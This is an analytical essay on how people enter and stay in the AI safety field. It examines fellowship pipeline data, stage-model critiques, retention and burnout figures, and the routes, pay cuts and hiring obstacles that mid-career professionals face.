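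The rates probably do not carry over to AI safety. American colleges let many students switch majors, and one student who switches to biology rarely stops another from doing so. An AI safety employer with one vacancy can hire only one person, so a late entrant may take the place of someone who started early. A high share of late entrants also would not show that AI safety is easy to enter today. The field is so young that few people now in mid-career could have taken a course in it at 18, so most of them had to come from somewhere else.

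Small numbers would limit comparisons between groups in AI safety. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between women and men who graduated in the early 1970s (3.2% against 5.1%), a study needs about 1,700 people in each group. McAleese estimated that the whole AI safety field had 1,100 people in 2025. Studies can detect larger differences with fewer people, and courses with thousands of alumni could look for some of these differences if they recorded who their students were and what they did next.

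## Do people pass through the stages in order?

Many science graduates come to their subject late, and people may enter AI safety just as irregularly. In *The funnel or the individual*, Agarwalla and Khandelwal (2021) objected that the Centre for Effective Altruism's funnel wrongly implies that everyone moves in one direction through the same stages. They also objected that it defines the later stages by what people contribute to the movement, not to the world. Organisers who rely on it can overlook people who use the ideas without joining in, active members who may never reach the core, and people who leave.

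The evidence came from about 22 long interviews that Agarwalla and Benjamin Skubi conducted between July and September 2019, with follow-ups in February 2020. All the interviewees belonged to the effective altruism community and were seriously considering or already making a career change.

A software engineer called Edward in the write-up came across the movement's ideas between 2007 and 2011, increased his donations, and then spent a few years "on autopilot". In 2018 he began reading seriously, joined a local group and went to a conference. He came to want a job in AI alignment and attended an AI workshop in October 2019, but had to recover from a chronic injury before he could go further. Organisers who followed Edward for only five years after he heard of the ideas would have recorded him as a loss.

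Carla had already reached a late stage of the pipeline, working as a technical AI researcher, when she discovered that research suited her badly. She felt guilty about lacking the motivation for work she seemed perfectly suited to. Eventually she turned to mental health and decided to start doing therapy work.

Agarwalla and Khandelwal proposed a model based on a person's relationship with the ideas. Its stages are discovery, learning, exploration, a major change such as a new job or a giving pledge, and commitment that lasts more than five years. People can take several routes through them. One interviewee, Daniel, who trained as a nurse practitioner so that he could give away half his income, had no real exploration stage.

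The interviews cannot show how common such routes are. People in the middle of a career change have probably had less direct careers than people who settled quickly, and the five published journeys were chosen for variety.

Agarwalla and Khandelwal also conceded that their model is complicated, ignores how much more some people can contribute than others, and may not help organisers decide whom to help or when. Suppose an organiser has time for ten career conversations and 50 people want one. Using CEA's funnel, the organiser would favour people who are already contributing and might soon work full time. Using the individual approach, the organiser would help each person with their next step, but would still have to choose ten people. Agarwalla later agreed with a reader that the two models complement each other.

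### What 647 fellowship profiles show

Chris Clay's dataset allows a partial check of whether people in AI safety pass through the stages in order. Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes that could lead directly to a job. The programmes were MATS, GovAI, ERA, Talos, Apart Research, Pivotal (a research fellowship), PIBBSS (aimed at people with PhDs), Tarbell (a journalism fellowship) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Clay compiled the data in summer 2025, and the EA Forum index *Building the field of AI safety* dates the analysis to 2 January 2026.

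| Fellowship | Profiles | Held an earlier fellowship | Held a later fellowship |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart Research | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

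Few of these profiles match the route that field-builders often describe for researchers, which runs from BlueDot's course through ARENA, SPAR and MATS to a junior job. Only 15% of the MATS fellows listed any earlier fellowship, even though Clay counted programmes such as SPAR and ARENA as fellowships.

Some people had surely done an earlier programme and not listed it. Clay warned that fellows are much less likely to list junior programmes than prestigious ones. But if everyone in the dataset had done an earlier fellowship, about seven in eight must have omitted it, so it is more likely that many of them skipped that stage. They may still have taken an introductory course, which Clay's figures do not cover.

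Clay was surprised that earlier fellowships were barely more common than later ones. This is weak evidence that the programmes have no order, because moves among the nine programmes count towards both totals and so tend to make them similar. A move from ERA to GovAI, for example, is a later fellowship for ERA and an earlier one for GovAI.

ERA fellows were about three times as likely as MATS fellows to do another fellowship afterwards, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. MATS fellows were about twice as likely to have done another fellowship before MATS as after it. Clay treated the nine programmes as roughly equal in seniority, but one reader who had applied to several thought MATS and GovAI expected more knowledge of the field than ERA, Pivotal or Talos. If that is right, some people who seem to be repeating a stage are moving to a more advanced programme.

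The figures for the smallest programmes are less reliable. Clay found nine direct links between GovAI and IAPS, but only four of the 12 people listed under IAPS had done any other fellowship. So at least five of the people who did both must be listed only under GovAI.

#### How many stay in the field

Clay also estimated that about 80% of former fellows still worked in AI safety. Clay made this estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement, rather than a formal definition, to decide which jobs counted. Around 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

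The dataset includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, a group Clay put at between a third and a half of all alumni. Someone who has left the field has less reason to mention it. If 80% of the people Clay found work in AI safety, and the missing alumni are half as likely to, the share for all alumni is 53–60%. Without the assumption about the missing alumni, it could be anywhere from 27% to 93%.

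The 80% matched MATS's own figure, which Clay found encouraging, but the two figures are not fully independent because MATS fellows make up a third of the dataset. Both may also overrepresent people who are still involved.

### Are repeated fellowships wasteful?

Clay thought it inefficient for more than 10% of fellows to do another fellowship. One reader found that, on average, 10% of each MATS class had done MATS before, and compared these repeat fellows to undergraduates who do several internships before choosing a career. Another reader saw a fellowship as money and mentoring for a career change, which might take some people three months and others six.

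The moves between programmes give only limited support to the comparison with internships. MATS was most often linked with SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA, which are also mainly technical. GovAI was most often linked with ERA, IAPS and Talos, which Clay also classed as governance programmes. Most people who moved apparently didn't switch between technical research and policy, but they may still have been trying different topics or mentors within the same kind of work.

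Counting fellowships is also a poor way to measure time in training. According to *Applying to MATS* (2026), about 75% of MATS fellows continue into an extension after the 12-week programme, and extensions account for about 60% of all the time fellows spend there. That implies an average extension of about 24 weeks, so a fellow who stays on trains for about 36 weeks in total. Clay's method would count those 36 weeks as one fellowship, but would count two 12-week fellowships elsewhere, which total only 24 weeks, as two. The extensions may also help explain why so few MATS fellows go on to another programme.

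A second fellowship is most useful if the person learns something new, or if their first mentor needed longer to judge their work. MATS decides on extensions partly by a blind review of fellows' work, whereas a new programme has to start with an application form. A second fellowship is less useful if the person is ready for a job and needs an income while looking for one. Ross suspects this is true of many people who go from fellowship to fellowship. One of Clay's readers wondered how many fellows return mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant.

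Programmes could test this by letting successful applicants who have already done a fellowship choose between a place and a grant to fund their job search. If many chose the grant and found work just as quickly as those who took a place, their places could go to newcomers. In a class of 100 with the average share of repeat fellows, this would free at most 12 places.

People also repeat the application stage. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS had applied before. Someone who gets in on the third attempt is counted as two rejections and one success, even though they never dropped out.

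### Which departures should change a programme's decisions?

People can depart from the usual order by skipping a stage, repeating one, leaving and returning, or contributing without ever joining the field. A stage model can include repeat fellowships fairly easily by separating first-time fellows from repeat fellows, and could then use a separate rate of getting jobs for each group. A programme should change its decisions only if those rates differ, or if repeat fellows take places that newcomers would use better.

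#### Skipping a stage

A Markov model can include people who skip stages. But field-builders would still have to decide whether to require earlier stages, and MATS's records suggest they should not.

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted how many kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses or research programmes, each summer 2026 applicant had done. Applicants ranked by mentors had done more kinds than unranked applicants in 52.5% of pairwise comparisons, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. Length of involvement predicted ranking somewhat better, at about 60%, among the 1,235 people who gave a usable answer.

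Applicants also had to rank a set of AI risks, and MATS scored how closely their order matched a reference order. Of the applicants in the top fifth by this score, mentors ranked 15.1%, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. This suggests that applicants' views about AI risk mattered more than how many kinds of activity they had done, though someone can have good reasons to disagree with the reference order.

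These results do not show that introductory courses are useless. The count treats a short course the same as a year of research training, and a fault in the form made the details of each unreliable, so MATS could not check whether a particular course helped. But requiring an earlier programme would exclude some applicants whom mentors want. The analysis suggests asking instead what applicants have built, published or contributed. This would let people who learned on their own, including those from other careers, show what they can do.

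#### Leaving and returning

A Markov model can also include people who leave and return, but it needs data on how often they come back. Clay's profiles were collected at one time, and Clay has suggested using them to find out how many fellows remain after one, two and three years. Three years would still be too short to capture people like Edward, who took seven years or more to become seriously involved.

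*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026), by a participant in the Generator Residency, argues that the field pays too little attention to people once they have joined. It describes another resident who arrived well connected and fairly sure about making a major life change to work on AI safety. They burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career and gave up some of the AI safety work they were already doing. A programme that counted placements soon after it ended could easily record someone like this as a success.

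The same article cites a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, and people who consider leaving may stay. One commenter suspected that short-term work was driving people away, as it does early in academic careers, and suggested surveying people about how they found and funded their first work in the field.

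How long people stay could matter as much as how many are recruited. If 30 people enter each year and stay for two years on average, the field levels off at 60 people. Raising the average stay to three years would increase that to 90, as would recruiting 15 more people each year. Funders should compare the cost of recruiting people with the cost of giving them better managers, more suitable roles or longer contracts. They also need to know how many people return after leaving, since keeping in touch with former fellows might be cheaper than finding new ones.

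#### Contributing from outside

People who never take a job in AI safety may still help, for example by donating money or applying what they learned about AI safety to a government job. Adding more routes to a stage model would not account for these people, because they never reach its last stage. Someone has to decide whether their contribution counts as a success, and how much it is worth.

A student organiser who commented on Agarwalla and Khandelwal's article suggested tracking people's beliefs, actions, attendance and support for the group separately. Some of the organiser's regular attendees came largely for the conversation, and probably the free pizza, without seeming to change their beliefs or plans. Daniel, by contrast, organised his career around giving but had little contact with his local group. A funnel based on attendance would place those attendees ahead of him.

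A programme that counts outside contributions could claim almost any former participant as a success. To prevent this, it could choose a few specific outcomes before a class begins, such as a donation above a certain size or a change to a safety policy at work, and later ask every participant about them.

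## How do experienced professionals enter the field?

People with established careers can sometimes skip the research fellowships that younger entrants compete for. But most of those who have written or given interviews about changing careers spent months learning about the field and meeting people in it, often without pay, before taking a job in it. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | Usual stages it can skip | What it costs the entrant |
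|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring | Course, fellowship | Months of applications, often a pay cut or a more junior post |
| Move within an AI company or a government | Course, fellowship, outside job search | Perhaps very little |
| Advisory service | None, though it may make a fellowship unnecessary | No fee, and from half an hour to six weeks part time |
| Transition grant | None, since it pays for training or a job search | A secure job, and any income the grant does not replace |
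| Short course | Fellowship | Four days to eight weeks |
| Founding an organisation | Fellowship, job application | Months of unpaid work, then an income that depends on funders |

### Direct hiring

Apollo Research hired its people and operations manager, Joping Chai, from outside the AI safety community. Chai had worked for BCG X, Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division, according to the listing for the panel discussion *AI Safety Needs Generalists*.

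Many senior jobs are never advertised. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, the field-builder gergo (2025) guesses that employers fill 30–50% of paid posts without an open hiring round. They ask colleagues for names or start paying a volunteer. Conor Barnes, commenting on the article, put the share at over 80% for senior posts and about 20% for junior ones. If Barnes is right, a field that hired 50 senior and 50 junior people would advertise fewer than 10 of the senior jobs and about 40 of the junior ones. Studies of job advertisements, such as Żurek's, would then greatly understate the demand for experience.

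An urban planning consultant with 30 years' experience has given an unusually full account of looking for work in AI safety. By the end of 2024, the consultant had spent about 740 hours on the search over roughly a year, including some 140 one-to-one conversations. Fifty of the consultant's 51 applications in 2024 and early 2025 failed. The other led to a job as operations director at MATS in June 2025, when the consultant was about 59. The consultant's main skills had hardly changed during the search, but several people in the field could now vouch for them. Three of the references came from contract work and an AI safety incubator, which also led to six months as the unpaid, part-time chief operating officer of a small research group. The consultant had savings, a light workload and no deadline.

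*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes a freelance web designer's search for paid work in the field. Marais became worried about AI in late 2025 after watching a video. Two career advisers encouraged Marais to prioritise volunteering and take a course. Over six months, Marais redesigned one AI safety organisation's website and another's events page for free, while living on commercial work. By June 2026, Marais had promising leads but no paid contract.

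People who do get an offer may have to take a large pay cut. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, an essay prompted by interviews with senior people in AI assurance, suggests that a cut of about 50% is the most they can reasonably accept. Moving from the 90th percentile of pay to the 25th cuts a salary by around 40%, and moving to a smaller organisation takes off roughly another 10%. The total loss can be bigger, because charities rarely offer bonuses or shares. Someone who leaves a job with a $200,000 salary and $200,000 a year in shares for a $100,000 charity salary gives up three quarters of their income.

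The essay's conditions also include at least two years of secure funding and a role that looks like a step up. These are one writer's conditions, and plenty of people have accepted less. But they help explain why a job funded by a one-year grant may attract only people early in their careers.

### Moves within a company or a government

An engineer at an AI company could transfer to a safety team, and a civil servant could ask to work on AI policy. Neither would need a course or a fellowship, and both might keep their pay and seniority. This could be the cheapest route, but there seem to be no published figures on how many people take it. Surveys of programme alumni miss anyone who moves this way without joining a programme.

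For government, the closest example is an anecdote from High Impact Professionals, a charity that helps mid-career and senior people do more good. One participant in its programme became a contractor for Utah's Office of AI Policy, working on forecasting and scenario planning. But this person came from outside the office and had already worked on AI safety before taking three years off.

### Advisory services

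High Impact Professionals' main programme is free and lasts six weeks. By May 2026, 79 of the 359 people in its first seven rounds (22%) had moved into careers the organisation considers high-impact, according to its *Applications Open for HIP's Impact Accelerator Program*. The 79 include people who founded charities in other fields or started companies to give money away, so the share who entered AI safety is unknown.

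An earlier memo from High Impact Professionals reports a higher rate for 2024, when 43 of 130 participants (33%) changed careers. If all 130 are among the 359, then 36 of the other 229 (16%) had changed careers. Many of those 229 joined in 2025 and had less time to find work, so the programme has not necessarily become less effective.

High Impact Professionals follows participants for longer than most programmes do, contacting them one, two and six months afterwards and then every six months. It estimates the value of each new job, reduces that estimate to account for what would probably have happened without the programme, and counts at most two and a half years of work. In its summary of 2025, it also removed a few previously counted career changes that never happened. These adjustments are still estimates, and the memo doesn't mention any comparison with rejected applicants.

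High Impact Professionals also keeps a directory where employers can look for candidates. By 2025 it had more than 4,000 profiles and 22 confirmed hires, or about one hire for every 180 profiles. The charity suspects that it never hears about some hires.

Successif, which concentrates on AI, has held more than 400 advising sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals, according to its *Insights for people transitioning into AI Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation*. It now reserves most individual advice for people in its AI programme. The session count doesn't show how many people found jobs, and neither service seems to have published a placement rate for AI safety alone, so the evidence that advice gets people into the field is mostly individual stories. The planning consultant's story is one of the more persuasive, because a Successif adviser suggested the conference where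 the consultant heard about the incubator.

### Grants and short courses

BlueDot Impact has awarded $5.3 million in 84 career transition grants, an average of about $63,000. The grants let people work full time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* invites applicants to explain what the money would change. This is a sensible way to avoid funding moves that would have happened anyway, though applicants have an obvious reason to say the money matters. Coefficient Giving has a similar programme. One recipient, Alexandra Souly, went through the early stages of the pipeline, taking BlueDot's AGI Strategy course while working as a software engineer at Microsoft. A grant then paid for her to leave and take a master's degree on the way to AI safety research.

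Short courses for professionals mainly teach them about the field, since they already know their profession. BlueDot ran one for experienced operations staff that covered the main ideas in AI safety and the role of each organisation, and included practical exercises. BlueDot's *Programs* advertises a fellowship in San Francisco in early 2027 as "years of AI safety context in eight weeks". It is full time, so most people with a job would have to take leave or resign, although BlueDot covers flights, housing and food.

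The published results of these courses are mostly ratings. Of those who rated BlueDot's operations course, 86% gave it five stars. Participants in a four-day bootcamp rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8.9 out of 10 on average, according to CEA's *Make your high-impact career pivot*. These ratings don't measure whether participants went on to work in the field, so both organisers would need to follow up with them to show that the courses work.

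### Founding an organisation

Founders need a funder rather than an employer. BlueDot's five-day Incubator Week offers up to $200,000 to people who want to test an idea and a co-founder. The incubator that the planning consultant joined accepted about 10% of some 250 applicants and required about 15 hours a week for five weeks. The consultant had wanted a job and applied reluctantly when the job search was taking longer than expected.

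Others have turned to founding organisations for similar reasons. Of the 18 experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 about moving into AI safety, five who had spent a long time on the usual routes were building something of their own, and three more were considering it. Some had registered companies or set up consultancies. One interviewee worried that this would produce many disconnected projects when existing ones needed help to grow. It also matters to funders whether someone founded an organisation because they had a good idea or because nobody would hire them.

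### What career changers and employers told interviewers

Before interviewing these 18 professionals and seven leaders and recruitment specialists, the same two interviewers ran a smaller study. They approached about 20 organisations and got seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from people in field-building and governance. Both interviewers were trying to move into AI safety and acknowledged that this made them more likely to see a problem. The 18 professionals in the second study included people who had moved into the field and people still trying to, but the results are not reported separately for the two groups.

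In the first study, employers said they found most of their operations staff and managers through personal connections. Some looked first for commitment to reducing AI risk and expected to teach everything else, while others thought that anyone willing to accept the field's pay and uncertainty had already shown enough commitment.

Nine career changers in the second study said they did not know which qualifications or activities counted with employers. One person with ten years' experience in product development was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what. Seven complained about a lack of useful feedback, and eight accounts described interviewers who were still learning how to assess experience in areas such as operations or communications.

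The process could also be very long. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the professionals eventually felt they could not keep trying. At least three had given up stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families.

One employer reported receiving 670 applications for a single post, and others said that AI tools now produced CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be genuine. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less suitable background did very well. So some experienced applicants fail because employers misread them, and others because they are worse at the job than their CVs suggest. The interviews cannot show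 how common each case is.

Several professionals thought employers were too afraid of hiring the wrong person. Suppose an employer can hire an outsider now, with a 70% chance of success, or wait six months for someone it is sure of. On average, hiring now gains 4.2 months of good work over waiting. Assuming a failed hire leaves after six months, waiting is better only if that person would do more harm than 14 months of good work could repair (4.2 ÷ 0.3). With a 40% chance of success, the threshold falls to four months. A bad hire in a team of five could plausibly do that much harm, especially if the job involves confidential work or relations with a government.

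### What a LinkedIn appeal brought in

The interviews covered people already trying to enter the field. In May 2026, a former Google employee tried to reach people who were not, with a LinkedIn post addressed to workers who had lost their jobs. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* reports that LinkedIn displayed the post 118,000 times in 12 days, partly because BlueDot paid to advertise it. About 2,200 people opened the linked article, and 27 asked for a call within the first day.

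Some people cancelled or didn't turn up, and about 11 calls had taken place when the results came out. The former Google employee had expected callers who already worried about catastrophic risks and needed advice on their next step, but many needed an introduction to the subject. People who had worked in trust and safety, which deals with harmful content and abuse on online platforms, tended to assume that AI safety was the same work applied to AI. A long guide to the field and a job board both confused people who had no one to explain them.

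Five of the callers seemed promising enough to stay in touch with. By July, at least five people had applied to BlueDot because of the post, one mid-career manager had won a place on a security residency, and an operations candidate had reached the late stages of a hiring round. The update mentions nobody who had started a job, but only two months had passed. The appeal brought experienced people in at the top of the funnel, so most still had to go through the usual stages.

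A job advertisement can have the same effect. One grantmaker applied to Coefficient Giving before taking any course, though applying for a job is usually the last stage. The application was rejected, which the grantmaker attributed to an obvious lack of background in the field.

### Experience or familiarity with the field?

gergo calls this missing background "context" and thinks it explains many early rejections of skilled people. It includes knowing what each organisation does, understanding ideas such as existential risk, and having taken part in the community. One professional could not understand why Open Philanthropy had rejected their application for a chief of staff job in the first round, until they went to an effective altruism conference and met the people who worked in the field.

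gergo expects context to matter most in management, strategy and field-building, and less in information security, communications and operations. For senior posts, gergo thinks employers often choose a less experienced insider because they don't want to keep arguing with a new colleague about which risks matter. An organiser who commented on the first interview study gave another reason. An accountant may be happy to remain an accountant, but a good manager will expect promotion to a job that involves strategy. If the manager does not understand the strategy, the employer must either block the promotion or accept worse decisions. Another organisation might also hire the manager for a job that needs more context.

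David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, requires applicants to take the risks seriously and to have thought about how soon advanced AI might arrive, but does not expect them to know terms such as "takeoff speed". He thinks AI safety groups have hired too many insiders, and has deliberately looked more widely.

The argument against preferring insiders is that employers often measure familiarity with the community instead of knowledge or commitment. Five people on the hiring side told the interviewers that some questions meant to test candidates' values in practice rewarded them for attending the right events, joining known programmes or using the right words. Several people told a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, although public health staff often have to make decisions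 with little information.

Geoffrey Miller, commenting on gergo's article, blamed prejudice against older people and a preference for left-leaning politics. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, had not experienced age prejudice and found that people listened to his ideas if he was open to theirs. Miller's claim about age has some support from gergo, who writes that employers will expect older people to be harder to persuade. An employer who rejects someone for that reason is judging them by their age, even if older people are harder to persuade on average.

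A field can also become insular without anyone being prejudiced. Ben West, who wants to hire generalists, finds it hard to describe the skill needed in a job advert. The word "senior" may put off talented young people, while asking for experience in the same job excludes people who could learn it. Asking trusted contacts for names solves this problem, but West admits it means hiring nobody from outside that circle.

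Employers could find out how many capable outsiders they turn away by giving applicants a work test before looking at their background, then counting those who did well but were later rejected for not knowing the field. One of the professionals interviewed suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government scheme. Applicants from any graduate subject took one assessment, which every federal agency recognised, and those who passed got two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has no single employer to run such a scheme, but High Impact Professionals' directory already marks more than 200 people whom about 40 organisations have recommended. Many of these people were finalists in hiring rounds.

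Organisations could test people more cheaply with short paid contracts than with permanent jobs. One commenter on Marais's article suggested hiring outsiders to write a communications strategy or review legal templates. Someone who connects lobbyists with 20 to 40 years' experience to policy organisations recommends the same approach, because the organisation gets expert help and either side can end the arrangement. Contracts suit freelancers better than people who would have to resign from a job to take one, but applicants would still give up less than they would by volunteering for months. Marais fears that such volunteering can lead to exploitation when people care about the cause and need unpaid work to get paid work.
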